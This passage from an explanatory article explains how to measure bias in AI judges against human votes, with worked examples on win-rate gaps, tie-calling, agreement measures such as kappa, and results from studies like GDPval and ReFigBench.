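Treating the two win rates as if they came from separate sets of pairs would give a wider interval, from −2 to 16 points. Some pairs are easy wins for X and others are easy wins for Y, which makes both win rates vary from sample to sample. Comparing verdicts on the same pair removes much of that variation. If several pairs share a prompt, they aren't fully independent, so the evaluator should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole prompts.

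A more precise estimate takes many more pairs. A margin of 3 points needs (1.96 × 0.5 ÷ 0.03)², or about 1,070. Detecting a gap of a given size is a slightly different problem. Lee's rule of thumb for the number of pairs needed to detect a preference 90% of the time is 2.63 divided by the square of the preference's distance from 50%. The rule assumes the same standard deviation of 0.5, so it also works here, with the gap in place of that distance. Detecting a 7-point gap takes about 540 pairs, and a 3-point gap about 2,900.

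Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two systems are equal, and such a result doesn't show that a judge is unbiased either. If the gap had been 4 points, the interval would have run from −3 to 11, which includes gaps larger than the one in the example. To show that any bias is small, the evaluator should decide in advance how large a gap would matter, say 3 points, and collect enough pairs for the whole interval to fit between −3 and 3.

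### Subtracting the gap for another family

Even a precisely measured gap could come from a preference for length or formatting instead of family.

To separate the two, the evaluator can repeat the comparison with Z, a model from another family whose answers resemble X's in length and format. Z faces the same rival, Y, on similar prompts, and people and the judge compare those pairs too. Suppose the judge gives Z a win rate 4 points higher than people do. Then

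family contrast = (judge − people, for X against Y) − (judge − people, for Z against Y) = 7 − 4 = 3 points

The subtraction removes whatever helps X and Z equally, such as a preference for long answers or a dislike of Y. The remaining 3 points are extra support that the judge gives X but not Z, a similar model from another family. Family preference could cause this difference, but so could a feature that X has and Z lacks, such as ending answers with a summary.

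The contrast also assumes that the judge's ordinary errors have the same effect in both sets, which may not be true if the human win rates differ. In the earlier example, a judge that flipped 20% of the verdicts each way left a 50% win rate unchanged but turned 70% into 62%. If X's human win rate against Y were 50% and Z's were 70%, the gaps between the judge's and human win rates would be 0 and −8 points, and a judge with no family preference would appear to have one of 8 points. Choosing a Z with a human win rate similar to X's avoids this.

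Z also has to be the model that resembles X. A gap of 4 points for Z is a gap of −4 for Y, so an evaluator who picked a side at random could get a contrast of either 3 or 11. Averaging the two directions doesn't help, because the average is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

The largest drawback is lower precision. Each gap has its own sampling error, and subtracting one gap from the other combines these errors. With 200 pairs in each set and a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, the margin of error is almost 10 points, so a contrast of 3 points has an interval from −7 to 13. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 2,130 pairs in each set. A column comparison, in which judges from other families assess the original pairs, needs no human votes, but it can't show which judge is closer to human preferences.

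### Correcting many judge verdicts with a few human ones

An evaluator may have judge verdicts on thousands of pairs but human votes on only a few hundred. Prediction-powered inference uses the small set to estimate the judge's average error, then removes that error from the large set:

corrected win rate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small set

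Suppose the judge in the example also compares X and Y on 5,000 other prompts and gives X 58%. On the 200 pairs with human votes, its scores were 7 points too high on average, so the corrected win rate is 58 − 7 = 51%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate has no systematic error at any sample size. Unlike the correction based on the judge's two error rates, it doesn't require estimating each rate separately. But the 200 pairs must be a random sample of the same kind of pairs as the 5,000, and the judge must work the same way on both sets.

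Even a change in output format can break that last condition. In *Whose Gold?*, a judge assessed 500 items twice, giving its verdicts in a structured format on one run and as a single word or symbol on the other. The two runs agreed on only 47.2% of the items. Of the verdicts that switched between A and B, 146 moved from A to B and only 3 from B to A, so a correction measured in one format would be wrong for the other.

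Removing the average error doesn't guarantee a more precise result. The sampling variance of the corrected win rate has two parts:

variance = (variance of the judge's scores ÷ size of the large set) + (variance of the judge–human differences ÷ size of the small set)

The first part almost disappears when the large set has thousands of pairs, but the second depends on how closely the judge's scores match people's scores on each pair. In the example, the differences between the two have a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with 0.45 for people's scores alone. The corrected win rate therefore has a margin of about 7 points, while averaging the 200 human votes and ignoring the judge would give 6.2.

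A refinement gives the judge a weight, λ, between 0 and 1:

corrected win rate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the small set)

This formula is the same as the first when λ is 1 and uses only the human votes when λ is 0. The best λ depends on how strongly the judge's scores correlate with people's, and is about 0.4 here. The corrected win rate is then 50 + 0.4 × (58 − 57) = 50.4%, with a margin of 5.7 points. The 5,000 judge verdicts reduce the margin by only half a point.

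#### How many human votes this can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method of this kind can do much better. They considered scores with two values, such as a win or a loss, and asked how many human labels would give the same precision without the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's, the judge's verdicts can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most

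1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

The limit for the weighted correction is the same when ties add a third score. In the worked example, ρ is about 0.4, so the correction can make the 200 human votes give at most as precise an estimate as about 240 human votes would alone. Millions of extra judge verdicts wouldn't raise that number, because they make the judge's average more precise without showing how far it is from the human average.

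The paper's main theorem concerns new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with the true scores no more often than the model succeeds, and both rates are at least 50%, then ρ² is at most one half. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, so the evaluator still needs at least half as many human labels as without the judge.

A judge can seem accurate and still help little. Suppose people prefer X in 90 of 100 pairs and the judge agrees with them on 90. A program that always answered "X" would agree with people just as often, but it would identify none of the ten pairs that X lost. With ten errors, the judge may miss many of those losses or count some of X's wins as losses.

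The theorem's condition isn't met in close contests where the judge agrees with people more often than X wins, but the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's still limits how many human labels the judge can save. If two systems are evenly matched, there are no ties, and the judge makes errors equally in both directions, 80% agreement makes a set of human labels worth at most 1.56 times as many. Under the same conditions, the judge has to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs to more than double the labels' value.

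Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for older judges on a multiple-choice test and on MT-Bench. It stayed below two on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge. On the multiple-choice test, it exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the limit somewhat, but not above two for the strongest models tested. The theorem also applies to newer judges, but their limit could be higher on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, the limit rises from two to four.

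The condition can also hold in real comparisons. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-4 Turbo won about 76% of 5,360 comparisons with other models, while the AI judge agreed with people on 68% of the full dataset. If the judge was no more accurate on those comparisons than on the full dataset, always voting for GPT-4 Turbo would have matched people more often than the judge did, and the judge could at most have doubled the value of the human votes. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict when the judge and people would agree, because extra judge verdicts don't help if they are unreliable.

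With very few human votes, even the weighted correction can be unreliable, because the evaluator must estimate λ from the same votes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* cites evidence that such corrections sometimes do worse than the human labels alone, and its software does not report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels. In about 3.7 million simulated tests where no difference existed, the corrected tests kept false positives near the intended rate. The correction may therefore be useful mainly for protecting against the judge's bias, while saving only a modest number of labels.

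The standard formulas also assume that earlier votes don't affect which pairs people see next. That assumption fails when an evaluator uses earlier votes to pick the closest match-ups for people to judge. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built this way.

### When a judge avoids bias by calling more ties

A judge that called all 200 pairs in the example a tie would give X a win rate of 50%. People also gave X 50%, so the gap would be zero, even though the judge's verdicts would be uninformative. Instructions meant to reduce bias can lead real judges to call more ties.

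Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges' preference for answers that look well sourced. They added source titles, citation markers and similar decoration to plain answers without changing the content. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated version in 85.8% of one set of pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. The researchers then tried four increasingly strict prompts, from a warning about citations to an instruction that required ties. The stricter prompts suppressed the preference, and the judges still got at least 93% of verdicts right when one answer was clearly wrong.

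By those two tests, the stricter prompts had worked. But the researchers also used 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion and the decorated one left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people compared them independently, and both preferred the plain, complete answer in 91. The judges increasingly called these pairs ties:

| Judge | Chose the better answer, correctness-first prompt | Chose the better answer, strictest prompt |
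|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 11–15% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 79.0% | 11–15% |
| GPT-5.5 | not listed here | 2.0% |

The strictest prompt was a deliberate stress test, but the correctness-first prompt resembles instructions that evaluators commonly use. Under that prompt, Claude called ties on 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, while people called ties on only 9. Only about five of each judge's ties were on pairs that people also tied.

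Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of tie. If two answers have the same content, a tie is correct. If people can barely choose between them, a tie is a reasonable expression of uncertainty. People called ties on 96% of 100 such borderline pairs, and the judges did so on 96% to 100% under the middle prompts. But if people consistently see a difference, a tie loses information that the evaluator needed.

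A judge can also change win rates by calling ties where people see a difference. Suppose people prefer X to Y in 60 of 100 pairs because its reasoning is more complete, and see no difference in the other 40. Counting each tie as half a win, X's win rate is 80%. A judge that picks X in only 9 of those 60 pairs and calls everything else a tie gives X 54.5%. X's lead over 50% shrinks from 30 points to 4.5, even though the judge has no preference for citations. If people had preferred each model in 30 pairs, the same judge would have given the correct 50%, so a test on evenly matched systems can miss the problem.

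The paired table can show how often the judge calls a tie when people see a difference. In the 200-pair example, the judge called 20 ties. People also called ties on 8 of those pairs, but they named a winner on the other 12. People named a winner on 160 pairs in total, so the judge called ties on 7.5% of them. An evaluator who changes the judge's prompt to reduce bias should check whether that share rises.

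Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to remove the citation preference without losing real differences. One call to the judge model rewrites each answer as a plain record of its conclusion, reasoning and omissions. A second call compares the two records without seeing the original citations. The three commercial judges then chose the better answer in 97% to 100% of the pairs with incomplete reasoning. The method cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much as a single call, and the first call can make mistakes. That call also lists missing steps, so it does part of the judging before the comparison.

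Judges' scores sometimes miss differences between answers because of the scoring scale rather than the prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) studied a judge that scored answers separately and often gave two answers the same score. The researchers took 3,662 pairs with equal scores in which the reference ranked one answer higher, and asked the judge to compare the answers directly. It picked a winner in 97.9% of the pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Direct comparison recovered many of the differences the scores had missed, but it also turned some ties into wins for the worse answer.

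## What agreement between judges and people can establish

Researchers who check a judge against people often report the percentage of verdicts on which the two agree instead of comparing their win rates. If agreement is high, they treat the judge as a substitute for human raters. High agreement suggests that the judge responds to some of the same things as people. But agreement also depends on how the researchers count ties and how closely matched the systems are, and a judge that agrees with people on most verdicts can still inflate one system's win rate.

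### Several scores for the same verdicts

In the earlier example of 200 pairs, the judge and people gave the same verdict on 116 pairs and chose opposite winners on 40. On the other 44, one side called a tie and the other named a winner. Those verdicts produce very different scores:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 116 ÷ 200 | 58% |
| Percent agreement, ties excluded | 108 ÷ 148 | 73% |
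| Agreement with half credit | (116 + 44 ÷ 2) ÷ 200 | 69% |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.58 − 0.38) ÷ (1 − 0.38) | 0.32 |
| Correlation | verdicts scored 1, 0.5 and 0 | 0.41 |

Percent agreement is the share of pairs on which the AI judge and the person gave the same verdict. Excluding ties leaves only the 148 pairs on which both named a winner. The half-credit version counts a pair as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other named a winner.

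Kappa measures how much more often people and the judge agree than they would by chance. People chose X, a tie and Y on 40%, 20% and 40% of the pairs, and the judge did so on 52%, 10% and 38%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would be X on 0.40 × 0.52 = 20.8% of pairs, a tie on 2% and Y on 15.2%, for a total of 38%. The actual agreement rate is about a third of the way from 38% to 100%, so kappa is about one third.

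Kappa and percent agreement conflict most when one system wins nearly every pair. Here are two hypothetical sets of 100 pairs without ties:

| | Judge agrees when people prefer X | Judge agrees when people prefer Y | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched systems | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| X much stronger | 76 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 80% | 75.6% | 0.18 |

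In the second set, the judge misses six of Y's ten wins, but this hardly lowers percent agreement because Y has so few wins. A low kappa can also be misleading, as with the edited scientific sentences described earlier, where nearly every label was the same.

Neither measure shows which side a judge's errors favour. The two judges in the first section each agreed with people on 80 of 100 pairs and have the same kappa, 0.60, but one produced a win rate of 50% and the other 60%.

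Correlation measures whether the judge's scores rise and fall with people's, so a constant difference between them doesn't affect it. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models that scored the accuracy of 1,994 answers. Of the models, 36 reached a correlation of 0.80 with the average human score, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa. The paper illustrates the difference with a judge that marks every answer 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation could be 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45.

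Constant harshness cancels out in a pairwise comparison, but correlation can also miss a bias towards one system. Five hypothetical systems have these average win rates:

| System | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 68% |
| Second | 60% | 58% |
| Judge's own model | 50% | 58% |
| Fourth | 40% | 38% |
| Fifth | 30% | 28% |

The judge added eight points to its own model's win rate and scored that model level with a system that people rated ten points higher. The correlation is still 0.96 because the systems differ so much in quality.

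### How often people agree with each other

People don't always agree on which answer is better, so a judge can't match them all. Researchers therefore compare how often the judge agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. The second rate shows roughly how much disagreement to expect even without a judge.

The best-known comparison is the 2023 MT-Bench study (Zheng et al.), which collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers from six chatbots. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of first-turn votes, while people agreed with each other on 81%.

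Excluding ties removed about a third of the votes. With ties included, and with GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time on both the first and second turns. People agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first turn and 67% on the second. GPT-4 still agreed with people about as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates were much lower than with ties excluded.

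The exclusion can also make a poor judge look like a good one, as in the same researchers' data from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Agreement with voters, ties included | Agreement, ties excluded | Comparisons left after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude v1 | 53% | 84% | 48% |

Claude v1's agreement with people was 11 points below GPT-4's with ties included, but three points below with ties excluded. Claude v1 often changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. These inconsistent verdicts counted as ties, so excluding ties removed them from the score.

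Excluding ties when measuring agreement can also conceal a judge's bias. Suppose people prefer X in 30 of 100 pairs, prefer Y in 30 and call 40 ties. A judge picks the same winner as people in all 60 pairs where they had a preference, but picks X in every tied pair. With ties excluded, agreement is 100%, but the judge has raised X's win rate from 50% to 70%.

Agreement also depends on how closely matched the systems are. On MT-Bench, it rose from about 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for those furthest apart. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model will therefore probably see agreement near the bottom of that range, even if the published average is 85%.

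#### How a biased judge can beat the human figure

A judge can agree with individual people more often than they agree with each other, because each person makes some mistakes that others don't. Suppose most people, given enough time, would prefer X in 50 of 100 pairs and Y in the other 50. In practice, each rater votes for the answer most people prefer 80% of the time, and the raters' mistakes are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

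0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

A judge from X's family picks the preferred answer in all 50 pairs where it is X's, but in only 40 of the 50 where it is Y's. It is right 90% of the time, so it agrees with any one rater on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

This judge's agreement rate is six points higher than the human–human figure. The judge also gives X a win rate of 60%, although the raters' votes give X an average of 50%. All ten of the judge's mistakes favour X, while the raters' mistakes favour X and Y equally.

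### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two averages also leaves it unclear how close a judge has to be before it can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items, such as answer pairs. For pairwise verdicts, it works like this:

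1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each pair, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same verdict as the judge, and the share who gave the same verdict as the rater left out.
3. Count how often the judge's share was at least as high as the rater's, and how often the rater's was at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, the pair counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's count, as a percentage of pairs, is significantly higher than the rater's minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the lower cost of AI verdicts.
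5. Repeat for each rater and correct for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

For example, suppose one of the two remaining raters chose A and the other chose a tie. A judge that chose A matches half of them, while a left-out rater who chose B matches neither, so that pair counts in the judge's favor.

Suppose that over 100 pairs the judge does better on 20, the rater on 15, and they tie on 65. The judge is then at least as good on 85% of pairs and the rater on 80%. A five-point lead in a sample this small could easily be chance. With an allowance of 0.1, though, the judge passes if there is enough evidence that it isn't ten or more points worse than the rater, and these results provide it. The size of the allowance can therefore decide the outcome, so researchers should set it before they see the verdicts.

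Calderon and colleagues used ten datasets to apply the test to six models that are now old, including GPT-4o. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts they tried.

The original test needs the same people to label every item, which rarely happens when hundreds of online workers each label a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and takes three human labels for each. In a copy of the sample, it replaces one of the three with the judge's label, then compares agreement in the two versions using a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth of its original value. If agreement among the humans is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so disagreement with the judge included may rise to 0.66, which means agreement may fall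 to 0.34.

The study tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%) with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. With the best of five prompting methods for each model, they passed in 95 (47%). The result depended mainly on the task.

Passing means that a judge can replace a typical rater without much loss of agreement. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can still pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters, and they suggest testing each group separately where that matters.

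Neither test measures which system benefits from the judge's mistakes. With enough pairs, the judge that gave X ten extra wins would pass both, because it matches the other raters more often than a typical rater does. To find that bias, an evaluator has to compare the judge's win rates with people's, pair by pair, as described in the previous section.

### GDPval and the limits of an average

Both of these problems appear in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks produce work such as documents, spreadsheets and slide decks. The 220 public tasks took a professional an average of 9.5 hours each.

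Other experts in the same occupation then compared the models' work with a professional's. They saw the request, any reference files and the unlabelled results. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. Claude Opus 4.1 did best: the experts rated 47.6% of its results as good as the professional's or better. That figure counts ties as full wins, so it is higher than a win rate that counts them as half.

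The comparison may not have been completely blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the filenames but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Experts who recognised a model might have let its reputation affect their grades. Any such effect would become part of the human verdicts that researchers use to check the AI judge.

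#### The automated grader

The researchers also built an automated grader from GPT-5. To compare it with the experts, they scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the professional's work won. With *H* for the expert's score and *A* for the grader's,

agreement = average of 1 − |*H* − *A*|

A pair of verdicts scores 1 if they match, 0 if they pick opposite winners, and 0.5 if one is a tie and the other picks a winner. On this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

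The 65.7% is more fairly compared with the 70.8%, which uses the same formula, than with GPT-4's 66% on MT-Bench with ties included. The MT-Bench figure gives no credit when one judge calls a tie and the other picks a winner. On GDPval's measure, a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%, and more if the experts also called some ties.

The formula also ignores the direction of each error. The value of |*H* − *A*| is 1 whether the expert preferred the professional's work and the grader preferred the model's, or the other way round. Without the absolute value, errors in opposite directions would cancel, and the average of *A* − *H* would be the gap between the model's win rate according to the grader and its win rate according to the experts.

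The grader agreed less with experts on OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models favour their own answers. Part of the drop is probably because a stronger model's work is harder to tell from a professional's, since experts also agreed with each other less when they graded stronger models. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on models from other companies, which suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The agreement figures still can't show whether the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models or too harsh.

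An overall average can hide a problem like this. GDPval tested seven models. Suppose experts agree with each other 71% of the time on every model, and a grader agrees with the experts equally often on six of them but only 57% of the time on the seventh. The grader's average agreement is 69%, two points below the experts'. If all the extra disagreement favours the seventh model, and the rest cancels out, that model's win rate is 14 points too high. If the seventh model is a company's own new model, which it built the grader to test, its least reliable result is for the model it cares about most.

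The 65.7% figure also excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often failed to grade or was less likely to grade reliably. Some of these tasks needed internet access or a programming language other than Python. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts as graders and describe the automated grader as a cheaper, imperfect alternative.

### Close comparisons and ties

In a more recent study, *ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the judge appeared to beat the human benchmark by a wide margin. The study had AI coding agents rebuild 1,000 diagrams from research papers as editable PowerPoint slides. It tested four models, one of them in two agent programs, and each worked either by writing code directly or with specialised slide-making tools, giving ten set-ups in all. GPT-5.4 scored every slide out of 100. People compared pairs of slides blind and chose A, B or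 a tie.

People picked a winner in 2,990 of 4,270 comparisons, and the AI judge, GPT-5.4, had given the winning slide the higher score in 72.4% of those. On 154 pairs that more than one person judged, people agreed with each other 59.1% of the time. Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with an individual person more often than two people agree with each other.

That conclusion depends on whether the 59.1% includes ties, which the paper leaves unclear. If it does, the fair comparison is with the judge's agreement when ties count as a third verdict. The researchers calculated that by treating differences of up to 0, 2 or 5 points between the judge's scores as ties, and found agreement of 51% to 53%, with a kappa of 0.25 to 0.28. The judge would then be below the human figure instead of 13 points above it.

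Agreement also depended on how far apart the judge's two scores were:

| Difference between the judge's scores | Agreement when people named a winner |
|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% |

When the scores differed by less than two points, the judge did no better than chance. An evaluator could use its verdicts when the score difference is large and send the rest to people. That would improve accuracy but wouldn't rule out bias, since a judge that strongly favours a model may give it a large lead.

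Across the ten set-ups, the average scores from the judge, GPT-5.4, had a correlation of 0.958 with ratings based on the human votes. Both ranked the four set-ups that used GPT-5.5 highest. The human votes are good evidence that GPT-5.4 didn't rank them highest just because they used a model from its own family, although it could still have exaggerated their lead.

Despite the correlation of 0.958, the judge and people sometimes disagreed about which tools were better. People rated the specialised tools above direct coding in four of five comparisons, but the judge reversed the order in two of those four. People's ratings were almost level in one of the two, with Claude Opus 4.6, but favoured the specialised tools more clearly in the other, with a model called MiMo-v2.5. A developer choosing tools for MiMo-v2.5 would therefore have made a different choice using the judge's ratings than using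 people's. Fan and colleagues explain that people mainly rewarded slides that looked right, while the judge also deducted points when the arrows were no longer editable connectors.

#### Which disagreements can change a win rate

In the three-language comparison described earlier, Yoon and colleagues counted 20 opposite winners and 47 disagreements about ties among 292 pairs. Agreement was therefore 77%, and kappa was between 0.63 and 0.66 in each language. Counting each disagreement about a tie as half an agreement raises the 77% to 85%, and excluding ties instead raises it to 90%.

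Both the 20 reversals and the 47 disagreements about ties can change a system's win rate. If the reversals all favoured the same system, they would move it by 20 ÷ 292, or 6.8 points. The disagreements about ties, at half a win each, could move it by up to 8 points. To test for bias, an evaluator needs to know which system gained in each group.

The study used only one rater per language, so it could not measure how often two native speakers agree with each other. The judge's 77% agreement would look poor if two speakers agreed on 95% of these pairs, but good if they agreed on 70%.

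### When judges agree with each other

If an evaluator uses several AI judges instead of people, agreement among the judges shows that they are applying similar standards, but people may apply different ones. In the 2023 Arena data, with ties excluded, GPT-4 and Claude v1 agreed with each other on 95% of comparisons, but GPT-4 agreed with human voters on only 87% and Claude v1 on only 84%.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, studied agreement between people and newer AI judges on legal reasoning. GPT-5.4 predicted the outcomes of freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and explained its reasoning under three different prompts. Three senior law students and three AI judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) then scored how thoroughly GPT-5.4 handled each legal step, from 1 to 5.

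Raina and colleagues measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and works with more than two raters. It was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. But each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average, at 0.16 to 0.33. They conclude that the judges are reliable, meaning consistent with each other, but not a valid substitute for people.

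The low correlations are weaker evidence against the judges than they seem. The students gave mostly high scores and were within one point of each other 87% of the time, so much of the remaining variation was probably noise. If one student's scores have a reliability of 0.09, a standard formula gives a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three students. Even a judge that perfectly tracked the students' shared opinion would correlate at only about 0.48 with that average. The students and judges also ranked the three prompts in the same order. The judges may therefore be better than their correlations suggest, but their agreement with each other doesn't establish that.

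#### How many votes a panel is worth

Judges can agree because they are all right or because they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) separates the two by using items with known answers. Its formula converts a panel of *n* judges into the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of evidence:

effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation between the judges' errors)

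Nine AI judges count as nine independent votes if their errors are unrelated, but as only one if they always make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item in the whole test. Wrongly choosing "contradiction" accounted for 51% of the errors on those items, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the test. A unanimous vote would have repeated this bias toward "contradiction".

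Other panels give similar results. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family contributes more than adding another prompt for a family already on the panel. The panel still did better than any single judge in it, so shared errors limit the benefit of a panel but don't remove it.

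Counting every vote as separate evidence also makes results look more certain than they are. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes would. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated all the votes as independent found a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

For a test of style bias, the direction of the shared errors matters more than the number of effective votes. If every judge in a panel prefers bullet points more than people do, the panel will too, however many model families it includes. Only human verdicts can show how far the panel's preference is from people's.

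### Applying an agreement figure to new comparisons

Agreement with people is most useful when later comparisons resemble the ones in the test. Yoon and colleagues' judge matched the human raters on 77% of 292 pairs. If those pairs were a random sample of similar prompts and systems, the margin of error would be about five points, so an evaluator could expect roughly 72% to 82% agreement on further pairs from the same source. This assumes the same judge, judge prompt and tie rule, and the same or similar raters.

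A new model can make that forecast wrong, even if the prompts stay the same. It may be closer in quality to its rivals, which lowers agreement. It may also be the first model tested from the judge's own family, in which case high agreement on the earlier models doesn't show whether the judge favors that family. The evaluator needs human verdicts on some pairs that include the new model's answers, and should compare the judge's and the humans' win rates on those pairs as well as their agreement.

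Agreement also can't show that the human verdicts were right. When other experts reviewed work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's on GDPval, they judged it better in about 23% of their ratings. In the MT-Bench study, researchers showed people GPT-4's reasoning when their votes differed from its verdict. People called the reasoning reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes, while others may have been a response to a confident explanation. Agreement is also a poor measure of safety if many votes go to answers that are no safer than the alternatives, as in the clinical study described earlier.

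A judge's success on one task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another. In Omar and colleagues' tests, whether a model could replace a rater depended mainly on the dataset, so a judge that passes on chatbot answers still needs a separate test before it is used on legal arguments or medical advice. That test can be fairly small. For judges that passed with 300 items, about 100 items were often enough, provided several people had labelled each one.
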